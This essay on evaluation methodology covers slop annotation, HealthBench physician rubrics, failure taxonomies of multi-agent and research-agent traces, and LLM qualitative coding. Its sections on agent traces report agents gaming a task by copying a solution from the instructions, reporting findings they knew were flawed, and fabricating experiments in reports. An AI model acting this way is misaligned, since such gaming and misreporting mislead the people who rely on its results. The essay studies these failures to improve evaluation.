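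The paper says this "empirically validates the taxonomy", but the same annotators supplied both the codes and the verdicts. Someone who has just called an article slop will look for passages that justify the answer. The instructions may have made this worse. According to the paper's main text and the guide's closing note, annotators could also highlight passages in texts they hadn't called slop, but the guide's numbered steps tell them to highlight passages if they answered yes. An annotator who followed those steps literally would have left every "no" text without codes, so even a meaningless code would predict the verdict.

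The pooled result also doesn't match the result for any of the three annotators. For the first annotator, density, relevance, factuality and bias predicted the verdict. For the second, only density did, and for the third no code reached significance. A better test would use one annotator's codes to predict another's verdict, or collect verdicts from readers who had never seen the guide. The codes would probably predict much less in such a test, because the annotators agreed so little on verdicts.

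People may also react to things they can't name. Shaib's team used software to predict the verdicts from either standard text measures chosen to match the codes or grammatical features such as sentence structure. The grammatical features alone predicted best, although no final code in the taxonomy is about grammar. Their AUROC was 0.64 with one method and 0.68 with another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference from the other measures is uncertain with so few texts, but it suggests that any rubric built only from what experts say may miss some of what they react to.

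### Can a judge be wrong about slop?

Shaib and colleagues gave three models the annotators' full guide and asked whether each text was slop. In the table, precision is the share of texts the model called slop that humans had also labeled slop, and recall is the share of human-labeled slop texts that the model also called slop.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Precision | Recall | Share of texts called slop |
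|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 7% |
| People | – | – | – | 34% |

The models barely beat chance, since a judge that picked texts at random would have a precision of about 0.34. But the people also agreed with each other only at chance level. By the standard used in *Judge's Verdict*, which compares a judge's kappa with the kappa between people, all three models would count as human-like. The models are old by now, but a newer one couldn't agree with all three people either, because they don't agree with one another.

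Faulting a judge for each missed label is therefore unfair, but two other criticisms hold up. The models labeled texts as slop much less often than people did, so they were applying a stricter threshold. They were also bad at finding the faulty passages, on which people at least partly agreed. GPT-5's highlights had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.11, and five worked examples didn't help. The calculation for people is more lenient, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

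A small Qwen model that the team trained on annotated passages reached 0.32 and 0.30. The annotators' examples apparently reflected some practices that were missing from the written guide. The model may also have learned habits specific to these annotators.

When GPT-5 received one code at a time, it found bias in 91% of articles and low density in all of them, whereas people found bias in 14% and low density in 32%. An article can have a fault without being slop, so this doesn't contradict the 8% in the table. But a team relying on GPT-5 would conclude that almost every article was bad if it counted codes, and that almost every article was fine if it asked for a verdict.

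A fairer test would score the judge only on texts where all three annotators gave the same verdict, or ask it to predict how many of the three would say "slop". *SlopBench* avoids human verdicts by counting repeated and inflated phrases in 19,928 outputs from 18 models. Its counts are reproducible, but the ranking of models changes with the type of writing and how each measure is weighted, so someone still has to decide which patterns matter.

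### Physicians write the items

HealthBench starts from particular conversations and has no general definition of a good medical answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI, a language model generated most of the conversations from lists that physicians wrote. OpenAI then filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each of the 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation and 48,562 in total.

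Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. As in *EvidenceAgentBench*, penalties count in the numerator of the score but not in the denominator. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a UK government version of the test, illustrates this with a woman who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is indicated | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 |
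| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

A reply that did everything right would score 22/22, or 1. Adding an invented clinical fact would reduce the score to 14/22, or 0.64, while omitting the safety monitoring instead would reduce it to 15/22, or 0.68. In this example, an invention lowers the score only slightly more than an omission, however dangerous the invention is.

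HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which many conversations share. OpenAI defined them in advance for critical behaviours, such as sending people to emergency care, and describes the subset of the test that uses them as "Validated by 2+ physicians". Selecting criteria this way favours those that physicians can agree on, which is sensible for emergencies but could leave out a requirement that only one specialist would think of.

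### How far physicians agree

To check how well GPT-4.1 judged replies, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether the replies met the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

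The graders judged the criterion to be met 77% of the time, so two graders marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The actual graders agreed on 77.5%, a kappa of roughly 0.36. This is far better agreement than on the slop verdicts, but judging one criterion should also be easier than judging a whole text.

As a judge, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

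That result covers only the consensus criteria, which are a small part of the test. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were specific to one conversation. The physicians' verdicts don't show how well GPT-4.1 applies these criteria. GPT-4.1 may do better on them because they are more concrete, or worse because nobody selected them for agreement.

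Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of the disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so no physician stood out like the slop study's third annotator, who marked far more than the others. The criterion being judged explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, but at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

The clearest cause of disagreement was missing or ambiguous information in the conversation. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user left out something important or phrased it unclearly, compared with 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain. When the medical question itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. A team that wants more agreement might therefore gain more from clarifying its conversations than from rewording its criteria. But missing or ambiguous information explained only about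 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which can't be measured here because no physician graded the same case twice.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Physicians and a judge can agree that a reply meets every criterion even though it contains a dangerous mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 HealthBench questions in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took replies from OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

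The most common result was a tie. Farrow's team calculated how often the original scored higher, counting each tie as half a win, so that 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means the original always won. HealthBench scored 0.599. The original won most pairs for only three of 13 kinds of error. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected worst, although the reviewers agreed strongly that these errors mattered.

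This is because a physician can write "recommends paracetamol for the headache", but can't list every wrong dose a model might add. Question-specific criteria did somewhat better than shared ones (0.61 against 0.54), but only when they named the fact that the error changed.

Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each known kind of error. The added criteria caught 91% of fabricated evidence, but the judge also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended. In another test, software that looked up each claim in a reply found about 78% of the errors the rubric had missed. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the unaltered replies, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct. A high HealthBench score is therefore good evidence that a reply includes what physicians asked for, but not that it is safe.

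### Whose medical judgement

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object to relying on physicians' opinions at all. They argue that this can build regional biases and physicians' personal habits into the scores, which particularly disadvantages poorer countries, where diseases and guidelines differ. They propose tying each criterion to a clinical guideline and giving more weight to stronger evidence.

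*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports a comparison of clinical guidelines with the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench. An AI system made the comparison, and people checked the results. Of the 985 criteria about medicine, the guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. The 150 criteria not about medicine covered matters such as formatting or asking for context, which medical guidelines can't settle. Physicians' opinions evidently follow guidelines most of the time, but this doesn't answer the regional objection, because a criterion can match one country's guideline and be wrong for a clinic elsewhere.

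Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) would drop fixed rubrics, arguing in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that a rubric presupposes what makes an answer good. They instead had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers, mostly to questions that doctors had asked at work. The physicians still disagreed, with weighted kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. OpenEvidence ran the survey and its product came out best, so the result needs independent confirmation.

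### A rubric that draws on interviews

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the two routes for a Chinese medical test. Its 73 general criteria came from expert interviews, existing measures and earlier literature. Using these criteria as a reference, 141 physicians then built 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of its own.

Several of the general criteria are about fairness. One is whether the system avoids overlooking symptoms in women, older people or minorities. Blaming a woman's chest pain on anxiety would be an example of overlooking them. The list doesn't show which criteria came from the interviews. Some criteria, such as whether developers have a mechanism for correcting systematic errors, can't be scored from a single reply. This is a common problem with criteria from interviews, because people naturally talk about the whole service, not just one answer.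 The physicians could leave these criteria out when they wrote the rubric for a case.

Zheng's team also asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, an answer met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Physicians also scored low on HealthBench, where the replies they wrote without AI help averaged 0.13 out of 1. They may have hurried their answers, but rubric writers also tend to list everything a reply could usefully contain, while a physician answering a patient has to choose. Such a rubric can reward a long, exhaustive reply over the short one a good doctor would give.

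### Codes or written items

The slop study produced seven criteria that apply to almost any article, while HealthBench produced tens of thousands, most of which apply to only one conversation. The tutoring rubric could use either kind. "Leaves the final answer for the student to work out" applies to every equation, but the judge has to decide what counts as leaving it. "Does not state that x = 5" is easy to check but can't be reused for an equation with a different answer.

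Written items also take much longer to produce. In *ClinConsensus*, a physician needed 8 to 16 hours to write a case with its rubric, and a second physician needed 2 to 4 hours to review it. But specific items make a judge's own knowledge less important. In a separate test of known medical errors, Farrow's team found large differences between weak and strong judges using a generic rubric, and smaller differences when the rubric listed the facts to check.

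Agreement was higher for HealthBench, with a kappa of about 0.36, than for any slop code, where it was at most 0.18. HealthBench's use of written items may not be the reason, because its figure comes from shared criteria that are as general as many codes and that physicians had already validated. The subject also matters, because doctors share training and guidelines that copy-editors lack. To separate these causes, researchers would need to ask the same experts to comment on the same outputs and write rubric items for them, code the comments into a second rubric, and have new annotators apply both.

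Until someone does this, a tutoring team could use codes to choose the topics its rubric covers, then have teachers write specific items under each code for a sample of problems. If a teacher wrote an item that fitted no code, the interviews probably missed something. If teachers wrote no items for a code, it might be too vague to score, or the teachers might not care about something that mattered to the students.

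## Grounded theory on records of AI behaviour

The copy-editors who marked slop and the physicians who graded HealthBench replies worked from finished text. An agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, can write a convincing report on an experiment it never ran, and only the trace, the record of those steps, shows that the experiment didn't happen. Several teams have therefore coded traces much as sociologists code interviews, then had an LLM judge look for the resulting categories in many more traces.

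Grounded theory suits AI traces better than interviews in one respect. An analyst who wants to test a category can run the system again on a task chosen for that purpose, whereas an interviewer has to find another willing participant.

### Fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to explain why teams of LLM agents often do little better than a single agent. Later studies of failing agents often compare their results with MAST. In ChatDev, one of the systems studied, agents play the executives, programmers, reviewers and testers of a software company and talk to each other until the program is finished.

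Cemri's team chose five such systems and two kinds of task, programming and mathematics, to get a variety of structures and goals. The team calls this theoretical sampling, though Corbin and Strauss meant something more demanding, in which researchers use the categories they are developing to choose what to collect next. Six experts then labelled the failures they saw in 150 traces, compared them across systems, wrote memos and stopped when further traces showed no new failure modes.

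This took each expert over 20 hours, but the traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. If the six had divided the traces equally, each would have had to read about five lines per second to finish in 20 hours. They must have skimmed, which is reasonable for long logs, but they could easily have missed a small mistake in the middle of one.

The experts' work led to 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | Share of all failures found |
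|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
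| | Withholds information another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checks the result incorrectly | 9.1% |

The percentages come from a later, larger set of traces. They add up to 100, so they don't show how many traces contain each failure.

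One event can fit several failure modes. In one trace, an agent in charge of phone functions didn't tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't ask, and its logins kept failing. Cemri's team uses this as an example of withholding information, but "doesn't ask for clarification" describes the supervisor just as well. Annotators need rules for such cases, and the team tried to develop those rules in a second stage.

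### Agreement after discussion

Three annotators independently labelled five traces from the original collection and discussed their disagreements. The team then reworded definitions and added, merged or removed modes. They went through this process three times, covering 15 traces with about ten hours of discussion. Kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds.

This kappa, like the one McDonald's team reached in its own review, measures how consistently people apply rules they have discussed, not how a newcomer would apply the written definitions. It would rise whether the ten hours improved the wording or only taught the annotators unwritten rules.

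The figure is also imprecise because each annotator makes only 70 yes-or-no decisions in a round (five traces times 14 modes). If two annotators each answer "yes" 14 times, kappa is 0.91 when they disagree on two decisions and 0.82 when they disagree on four. Rare modes are barely tested. A mode that occurs in 5% of traces has a 46% chance of not appearing in 15 random traces, and if no annotator uses a label, they count as agreeing perfectly on it.

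A team that revises its taxonomy until kappa is high enough may also stop after a lucky round. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) uses this kind of stopping rule. Four LLM annotators label five traces per round, and the process stops once their average kappa reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. Otherwise the system edits the taxonomy and tries again, for up to five rounds. If a poor taxonomy had a 30% chance of passing each round, it would have an 83% chance of passing at least once in five rounds, even if the edits improved nothing.

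Once the taxonomy was final, Cemri's team had people label traces from two systems that had not been used to build it, and kappa was 0.79. (The paper's introduction attributes this figure to the LLM annotator, but its methods section describes a round of labelling by people.) The 0.79 is a better guide than the 0.88 to how well the definitions work on new material, at least when trained people apply them.

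Annotators can also agree because they started from the same draft. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations for each trace. Two people then independently read the whole trace, checked the evidence and decided every label. Their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the label. Some of this agreement may come from the draft, since people tend to accept an assessment they see first. The study could have measured this effect by having both people label a few traces without the draft.

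### From 21 traces to 1,642

Cemri's team used OpenAI's o1 model to label more traces than people could read, giving it each trace with the definitions. Kappa with the human labels was 0.58, and rose to 0.77 when the prompt included examples that people had labelled, so the examples evidently added information missing from the definitions.

With the examples, o1's labels were 94% accurate, but mostly because the right answer was usually "no". It missed about a quarter of the failures that people had found, and people had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported. The sample was also small, because people had labelled only 21 traces across all the agreement rounds. The team then used o1 to label 1,642 traces from seven systems, at an average cost of $1.80 each.

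The labels did help with repairs. In ChatDev, the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. Cemri's team gave senior agents the last word and told the reviewers to check for problems specific to the task. ChatDev then solved 11 of 32 programming tasks (34.4%), up from eight (25.0%). Letting the agents return to earlier steps until the technology chief was satisfied raised the total to 13. On HumanEval, an established coding test, the first changes raised the score only from 89.6% to 90.3%, and letting the agents return to earlier steps raised it to 91.5%.

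### Failures in successful runs

Successful runs also contain failures, so a rubric that subtracts a point for each failure mode the judge finds would penalize them too. o1 judged that MetaGPT, another simulated software company, disobeyed the task specification in 33.3% of its successful runs and 16.7% of its failed ones. People had checked the outcomes of only 30 runs, so the difference is probably due to chance, but it gives no support for a heavy penalty for disobeying the specification.

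*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou et al., 2026) makes this comparison on a larger scale, using agents that debated questions over several rounds. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones, but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

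A team could cautiously use such a comparison to set weights. Sticking to a wrong framing is almost the same as getting the answer wrong, so naturally it predicts failure, and penalising it would add little to checking the answer. The penalty would be more useful for tasks where nobody can check the answer. But the comparison requires known outcomes, so the team would have to assume that the same errors matter in those tasks.

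### Research agents

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out a research project from the first idea to the final report. They turned published papers into 100 tasks and withheld the papers' findings. They ran eight combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, on these tasks. The resulting 800 traces make up AutoResearchEval.

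Many failures were invisible in the final reports. In one task, an agent had to learn to solve equations from training data. It found the exact solution to one of them in the instructions, submitted it and never opened the data. Its error was close to zero, so a judge that saw only the result would have given it top marks.

Fei's team sorted failures into 45 patterns and assigned each one a research stage and one of four root causes. Three experts labelled a sample of 50 traces over five rounds, revising the taxonomy between rounds, and reached a kappa of 0.85. The team then compared two Claude Opus 5 judges with the human labels. The first read only the transcript and reached a kappa of 0.53 on individual patterns. The second could also open the agent's files, run its code and follow a detailed rubric, and it reached 0.75. This comparison is the study's most useful result for anyone building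 a judge, although it doesn't separate the effect of file access from that of the rubric.

Fei and colleagues report that people agreed less about patterns that require judging the agent's thinking than about patterns that leave evidence in a file. The paper gives no separate agreement figures for the two kinds, but the judge's counts are consistent with this claim. For example, an annotator can recognize that an agent has become locked into a narrow set of hypotheses only by considering what else it should have thought of. The judge treated this pattern as established in 184 traces and as only partly supported in 309.

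The most common pattern also belongs to this less reliable group, but it is easier to check. In 660 of the 800 traces, the agent recognized a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. One agent claimed that a simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. In its review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable" because the network had hardly learned anything, yet it opened the abstract with the claim. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the two passages.

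The frequencies are less reliable than the examples. An automatic checker normally required the judge to list at least 28 problems, including at least ten in the execution stage and three in the agent's self-review. If the list fell short, the checker rejected the analysis and the judge had to find at least five more. The judge had to give evidence for each problem, and shorter lists were allowed for some runs, but a judge with a quota will include faults that it would otherwise have ignored. The prompt also told the judge to flag agents that name a flaw without fixing it, which was the most common pattern. The study is good evidence that agents do this, but its estimate that it happens in 82.5% of runs is poorly supported.

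It is also unclear who found the patterns. According to the main text, experts derived them by reading traces, but according to an appendix, they came from the judge's free-form analyses. If the appendix is right, the experts' agreement shows that people can apply the judge's categories, but not that they would have come up with similar ones themselves.

### Papers and bug reports

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, mostly coded other people's accounts of failures instead of full traces. They collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. They built a first codebook from the papers, then applied it to the GitHub cases. They added a type only when several cases showed a cause that no existing type covered, and then went back over the earlier cases. The final taxonomy has 65 types.

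In a pilot, kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between types were unclear. Li's team revised the codebook and then froze it. A second person, who had trained on other examples and couldn't see the earlier labels, annotated 150 GitHub failures and 80 from papers. Kappa with the original labels was between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the source and what was being labelled. These figures are lower than MAST's 0.88 but are better evidence that someone else can use the codebook, because the two people had not discussed the cases first.

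Li and colleagues also report agreement between a person and an LLM, DeepSeek-V3.1, separately from agreement between people. For the type of failure in GitHub cases, kappa was 0.65 between the two people and 0.81 between the person and the model, so averaging the two would have made the human labels look more reliable than they were. The model may have agreed more often because the candidate labels used in the annotation included LLM suggestions, although the two figures also come from different numbers of cases.

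The results depended heavily on where the cases came from. Failures of external tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub cases and 8.1% of those from papers. Developers file a bug report when a connection breaks, whereas researchers are more likely to write about how a model reasons. A rubric based only on the GitHub cases would have different priorities from one based only on papers, and neither source shows how common the failures are in ordinary use.

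When Li's team matched the two taxonomies, 63% of the GitHub cases belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The team also inspected 50 cases and judged that MAST's categories couldn't describe 39 of them. MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together, so its narrower subject explains the missing cases as much as any gap in its coding does.

### Harbor-Index

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, examined traces of leading models failing hard tasks from 45 existing benchmarks. Two annotators independently labelled 200 traces for 12 failure modes, with an overall kappa of 0.66. A Gemini 3.1 Pro judge agreed with the human reference labels at a kappa of 0.51, and then labelled 6,028 traces. Kappa was below 0.5 for six of the modes, so the team combined them under "Others" in its main chart. This avoids giving precise rates for unreliable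 labels, but it is little help to a developer who needs to know about one of those six modes.

When two annotators disagree, a team needs a rule for the reference label. Suppose that, out of 100 traces, both annotators mark a failure in five, and each marks a failure alone in a different five. The failure rate is 15% if one annotator's mark is enough and 5% if both must agree. Accepting one annotator's mark makes sense if people tend to overlook things in long traces, but less sense if the category is vague, because it also keeps every false alarm.

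Some failures come from a broken task rather than from the agent. Shi's team selected the hardest tasks for a new benchmark, Harbor-Index, and had people review them. About a third were broken. In one, the test required exact wording in log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct program would fail. An annotator who saw only the trace and the failing test might label this a coding error, and a judge trained on that label would learn to penalize good work.

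### Thirty traces by hand

Most product teams can't spare six experts for 20 hours each. Husain and Shankar describe a shorter procedure, which they call error analysis and revised in September 2026:

1. The team gathers traces of real use, or generates synthetic ones if it has none. An AI agent can group them and choose a varied sample to start with.
2. A domain expert reads at least 30 traces without suggestions from a model and writes free notes on what went wrong. This is the open coding step.
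3. The expert groups the notes into failure types and counts the failures in each. Husain and Shankar call this axial coding and consider it the most important step.
4. The agent searches the remaining traces for more examples of these failures, and the expert accepts or rejects its suggestions. They continue until new traces no longer reveal new types or change existing ones.

A pool of about 100 varied traces is usually enough, and the expert doesn't have to read them all in order. The team then builds evaluators for its own application. One sensible approach is to give each failure type its own LLM judge, with a definition, a few examples from the notes and a yes-or-no question. The team can check which judges agree with the expert and fix or drop the others.

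Husain and Shankar recommend that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, because early errors often cause later ones. This saves time but can hide a type of failure. Suppose a student asks the tutoring chatbot about 2(x + 3) = 14. The chatbot wrongly expands the left side to 2x + 3, leads the student to x = 5.5 and then praises the answer. The expert notes only the wrong expansion. If praise for wrong answers always follows some earlier mistake, it will never appear in the notes, and nobody will build a judge for it.

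*AgentRx* (2026) avoids this by having annotators mark every failure with its step number and a short description. They then identify the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent doesn't recover. This takes longer, but it keeps the later failures and doesn't treat an early slip that the agent corrected as the critical failure.

### What the short version keeps and drops

Husain and Shankar keep grounded theory's central idea that categories come from the data and change as more data arrives. Their stopping rule is stricter than waiting until no new codes appear, because the analysis also continues if a trace changes the definition of an existing type. For the tutoring chatbot, a trace in which a student only wanted to check a finished answer would change a definition, so the analysis would continue.

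Their axial coding shares little with Corbin and Strauss's except the name. It sorts notes into groups, which is closer to the third phase of thematic analysis. Corbin and Strauss would also ask under what conditions a failure occurs and what follows from it. "Makes algebra mistakes" is a usable category for a judge, but a developer would learn more from finding that the mistakes occur mainly when a bracket follows a minus sign. The procedure also has no step for relating the categories to a core category. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep that step in their automated version, described in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, but a team that only wants a list of things to check doesn't need it.

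Dropping theoretical sampling is a bigger loss. A grounded theorist would also look for cases likely to contradict a category, but an agent that searches for failures the expert has already described will find more examples of those failures, which can make the analysis seem saturated too early. A failure that occurs in 2% of traces has a 55% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 30, and the agent can't search for it if nobody has described it.

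### What people value and what comes next

Traces show how the sampled systems failed, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. Repeating finished steps is the most common failure in MAST. Given the same trace, a developer who pays for every step may care a great deal about the repetition, while a user who gets a correct program in time may never notice it.

A list of failures also can't distinguish between outputs that have none. If two agents each write a working chess program without committing any of the 14 failures, a judge based on MAST will rate the programs equally, even if everyone who tries them prefers the same one. To capture that preference, the team would have to ask people what they liked about the program, or record which one they chose.

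Changing the system can change which failures are most common. Cemri's team ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with the same Qwen model and found that agents failed to recognize when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev traces but only three of 100 MetaGPT traces. New kinds of work also bring new failures. The systems studied for MAST mostly wrote programs and solved maths problems, so its experts had little reason to create a category for fabricating experimental results.

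Li and colleagues tested their frozen taxonomy on 69 failures from later papers, and all but one, a failure called context collapse, fitted an existing type. This is encouraging, but some of the types are general enough to fit almost any failure, and the test included no new GitHub cases.

Teams can check for new failures more directly by asking someone who has never seen the list of failures to describe what went wrong. Pitre and colleagues had annotators do this for 200 failed debates before showing them the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described matched one of its detailed labels. A product team could repeat this with a few dozen new traces whenever it changes the model or the harness. Any description that fits nothing on the list would be a candidate for a new criterion.

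## Language models as qualitative coders

To build a rubric from free-form descriptions of what went wrong, someone has to code the descriptions and turn the codes into criteria. A language model can write criteria from a task description alone, but several teams have instead given a model people's comments or interviews to code.

### From comments to criteria in AutoLibra

Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLibra*, built a pipeline that turns comments about AI agents into criteria, which they call metrics. A person reads the whole trace of an agent's attempt at a task and writes one piece of feedback, which takes less than five minutes. The feedback has to point to particular behaviour, so "The agent is good at solving the task" is too general. Models do the rest:

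1. **Grounding.** GPT-4o splits the feedback into aspects and finds the part of the trace that each aspect refers to. An aspect consists of a behaviour, the person's comment on it and a plus or minus sign. One user liked the agent's holiday itinerary but complained that it froze near the end, which gives one positive and one negative aspect. Most traces yield one or two.
2. **Clustering.** OpenAI's o3-mini groups the aspects from all the traces into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. Praise for a quick reply goes under the same criterion as the complaint about freezing, because both are about responsiveness.
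3. **Judging.** o3-mini, now as an LLM judge, gives each trace +1, −1 or "not applicable" on every criterion. Each +1 or −1 is called a trait.
4. **Matching.** GPT-4o looks for a trait that fits each aspect and has the same sign.

Zhu's team likens grounding to coding, and clustering to developing themes. The team first tried ordinary statistical clustering, but it grouped the comments by task instead of behaviour.

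Coverage is the share of aspects that have a matching trait. Redundancy is the share of traits that match no aspect. Suppose the pipeline has produced four criteria for the tutoring chatbot: it finds the student's mistake, leaves work to the student, gets the maths right and keeps explanations short. Two students comment on their sessions, and the second had made no mistake to find:

| Feedback | Aspects | Traits from the judge | Aspects covered | Traits unmatched |
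|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It found my mistake straight away but then did the rest for me." | + found the mistake; − did the rest | + finds mistake; − leaves work; + correct maths; + short | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| "It went on forever and never asked if I'd done this before." | − too long; − didn't ask | + leaves work; + correct maths; − short | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Coverage is 3/4, or 0.75, and redundancy is 4/7, or 0.57. Coverage is below 1 because the rubric has no criterion about asking what the student already knows.

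To choose a final set, Zhu's team generates 20 sets of between four and 13 criteria. It keeps those whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best, picks the one with the lowest redundancy, and searches again around that set's size. If the tutoring team dropped the criterion about correct maths, coverage would stay at 0.75 and redundancy would fall to 2/5, or 0.40, so this rule would favour a rubric that doesn't assess accuracy. Neither student mentioned the maths because the chatbot got it right, but the redundancy measure counts the criterion as redundant because neither mentioned it.

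### How far the AutoLibra results go

The best coverage ranged from 60% on Sotopia, a simulation of social situations such as negotiations, to 88% on WebArena and WebVoyager, where agents use websites. Coverage dropped by less than 5% on feedback that the pipeline had not used to build the criteria. Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour lowered coverage much more, by up to 30% on one dataset, so the definitions alone evidently left out a lot.

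The small drop is encouraging, but it is measured imprecisely. For Sotopia and the two web datasets, the team held out 20 of 100 traces. At one or two aspects per trace, that gives 20 to 40 aspects, so five percentage points is only one or two aspects.

Five of the authors also wrote all the feedback except CoGym's, where 197 comments came from people who had worked with the agent. The team held out traces at random, so the same people's comments were on both sides of the split. The test therefore shows that the criteria carry over to new traces, but not that they would cover the complaints of people who want different things. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how the annotators' expertise affected the criteria.

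People reviewed 40 outputs from each of three steps on each of five datasets. They fully accepted 95% of the grounding outputs, 92% of the judging outputs and 90% of the matching outputs. If errors at the three steps were independent, about 79% of results would be correct at all three. The reviewers only had to approve or reject what a model had produced, which may have made them too lenient.

Nobody reviewed the clustering, because checking more than 400 aspects would have taken too long. Zhu's team treats high coverage as indirect evidence that the clusters are good. Coverage can expose a missing criterion but can't show that the aspects are grouped sensibly. For example, in the tutoring interviews, an analyst could put the parent's complaint about rushed explanations under "the student's own work" or under pacing, and either criterion would cover it.

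AutoLibra's criteria were often more specific than the categories experts had written for the same agents. Experts had put 44% of WebVoyager failures under "navigation stuck", which AutoLibra divided into four criteria, including recovering from errors and getting past access barriers. But none of AutoLibra's criteria covered problems with reading the screen, which the experts had found in 25% of failures. Its annotators read the traces as text, without screenshots.

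Two of the authors also used the criteria to improve an agent that plays a puzzle game, Baba Is AI. They rewrote its prompt to raise its scores on the criteria, ignoring whether it won. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7% over three rounds, which suggests that the criteria measure things that matter for winning. Some of the gain may have come from two experts studying the agent's failures closely.

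### Human and machine codes side by side

In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) tested coding by language models on 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being, which two researchers had already coded. The team needed eight versions of its coding prompt because early versions produced overly broad codes and made-up quotations.

Four experts then compared the human and machine codes for 24 passages without knowing which was which. In one passage, an interviewee was asked how the company promotes diversity and replied, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder had written "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The second code is more useful because the first gives only the topic.

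The experts preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 choices (61%). However, one expert chose them 20 times out of 23, while the other three together chose them 38 times out of 72 (53%), which is close to chance. This suggests that the model's codes were about as good as the researchers', but it is little evidence that they were better. All four experts are co-authors of the paper, although they didn't design the study or the prompts. Martinez Montes and colleagues also suspect that the experts sometimes chose the model's codes for their polished wording.

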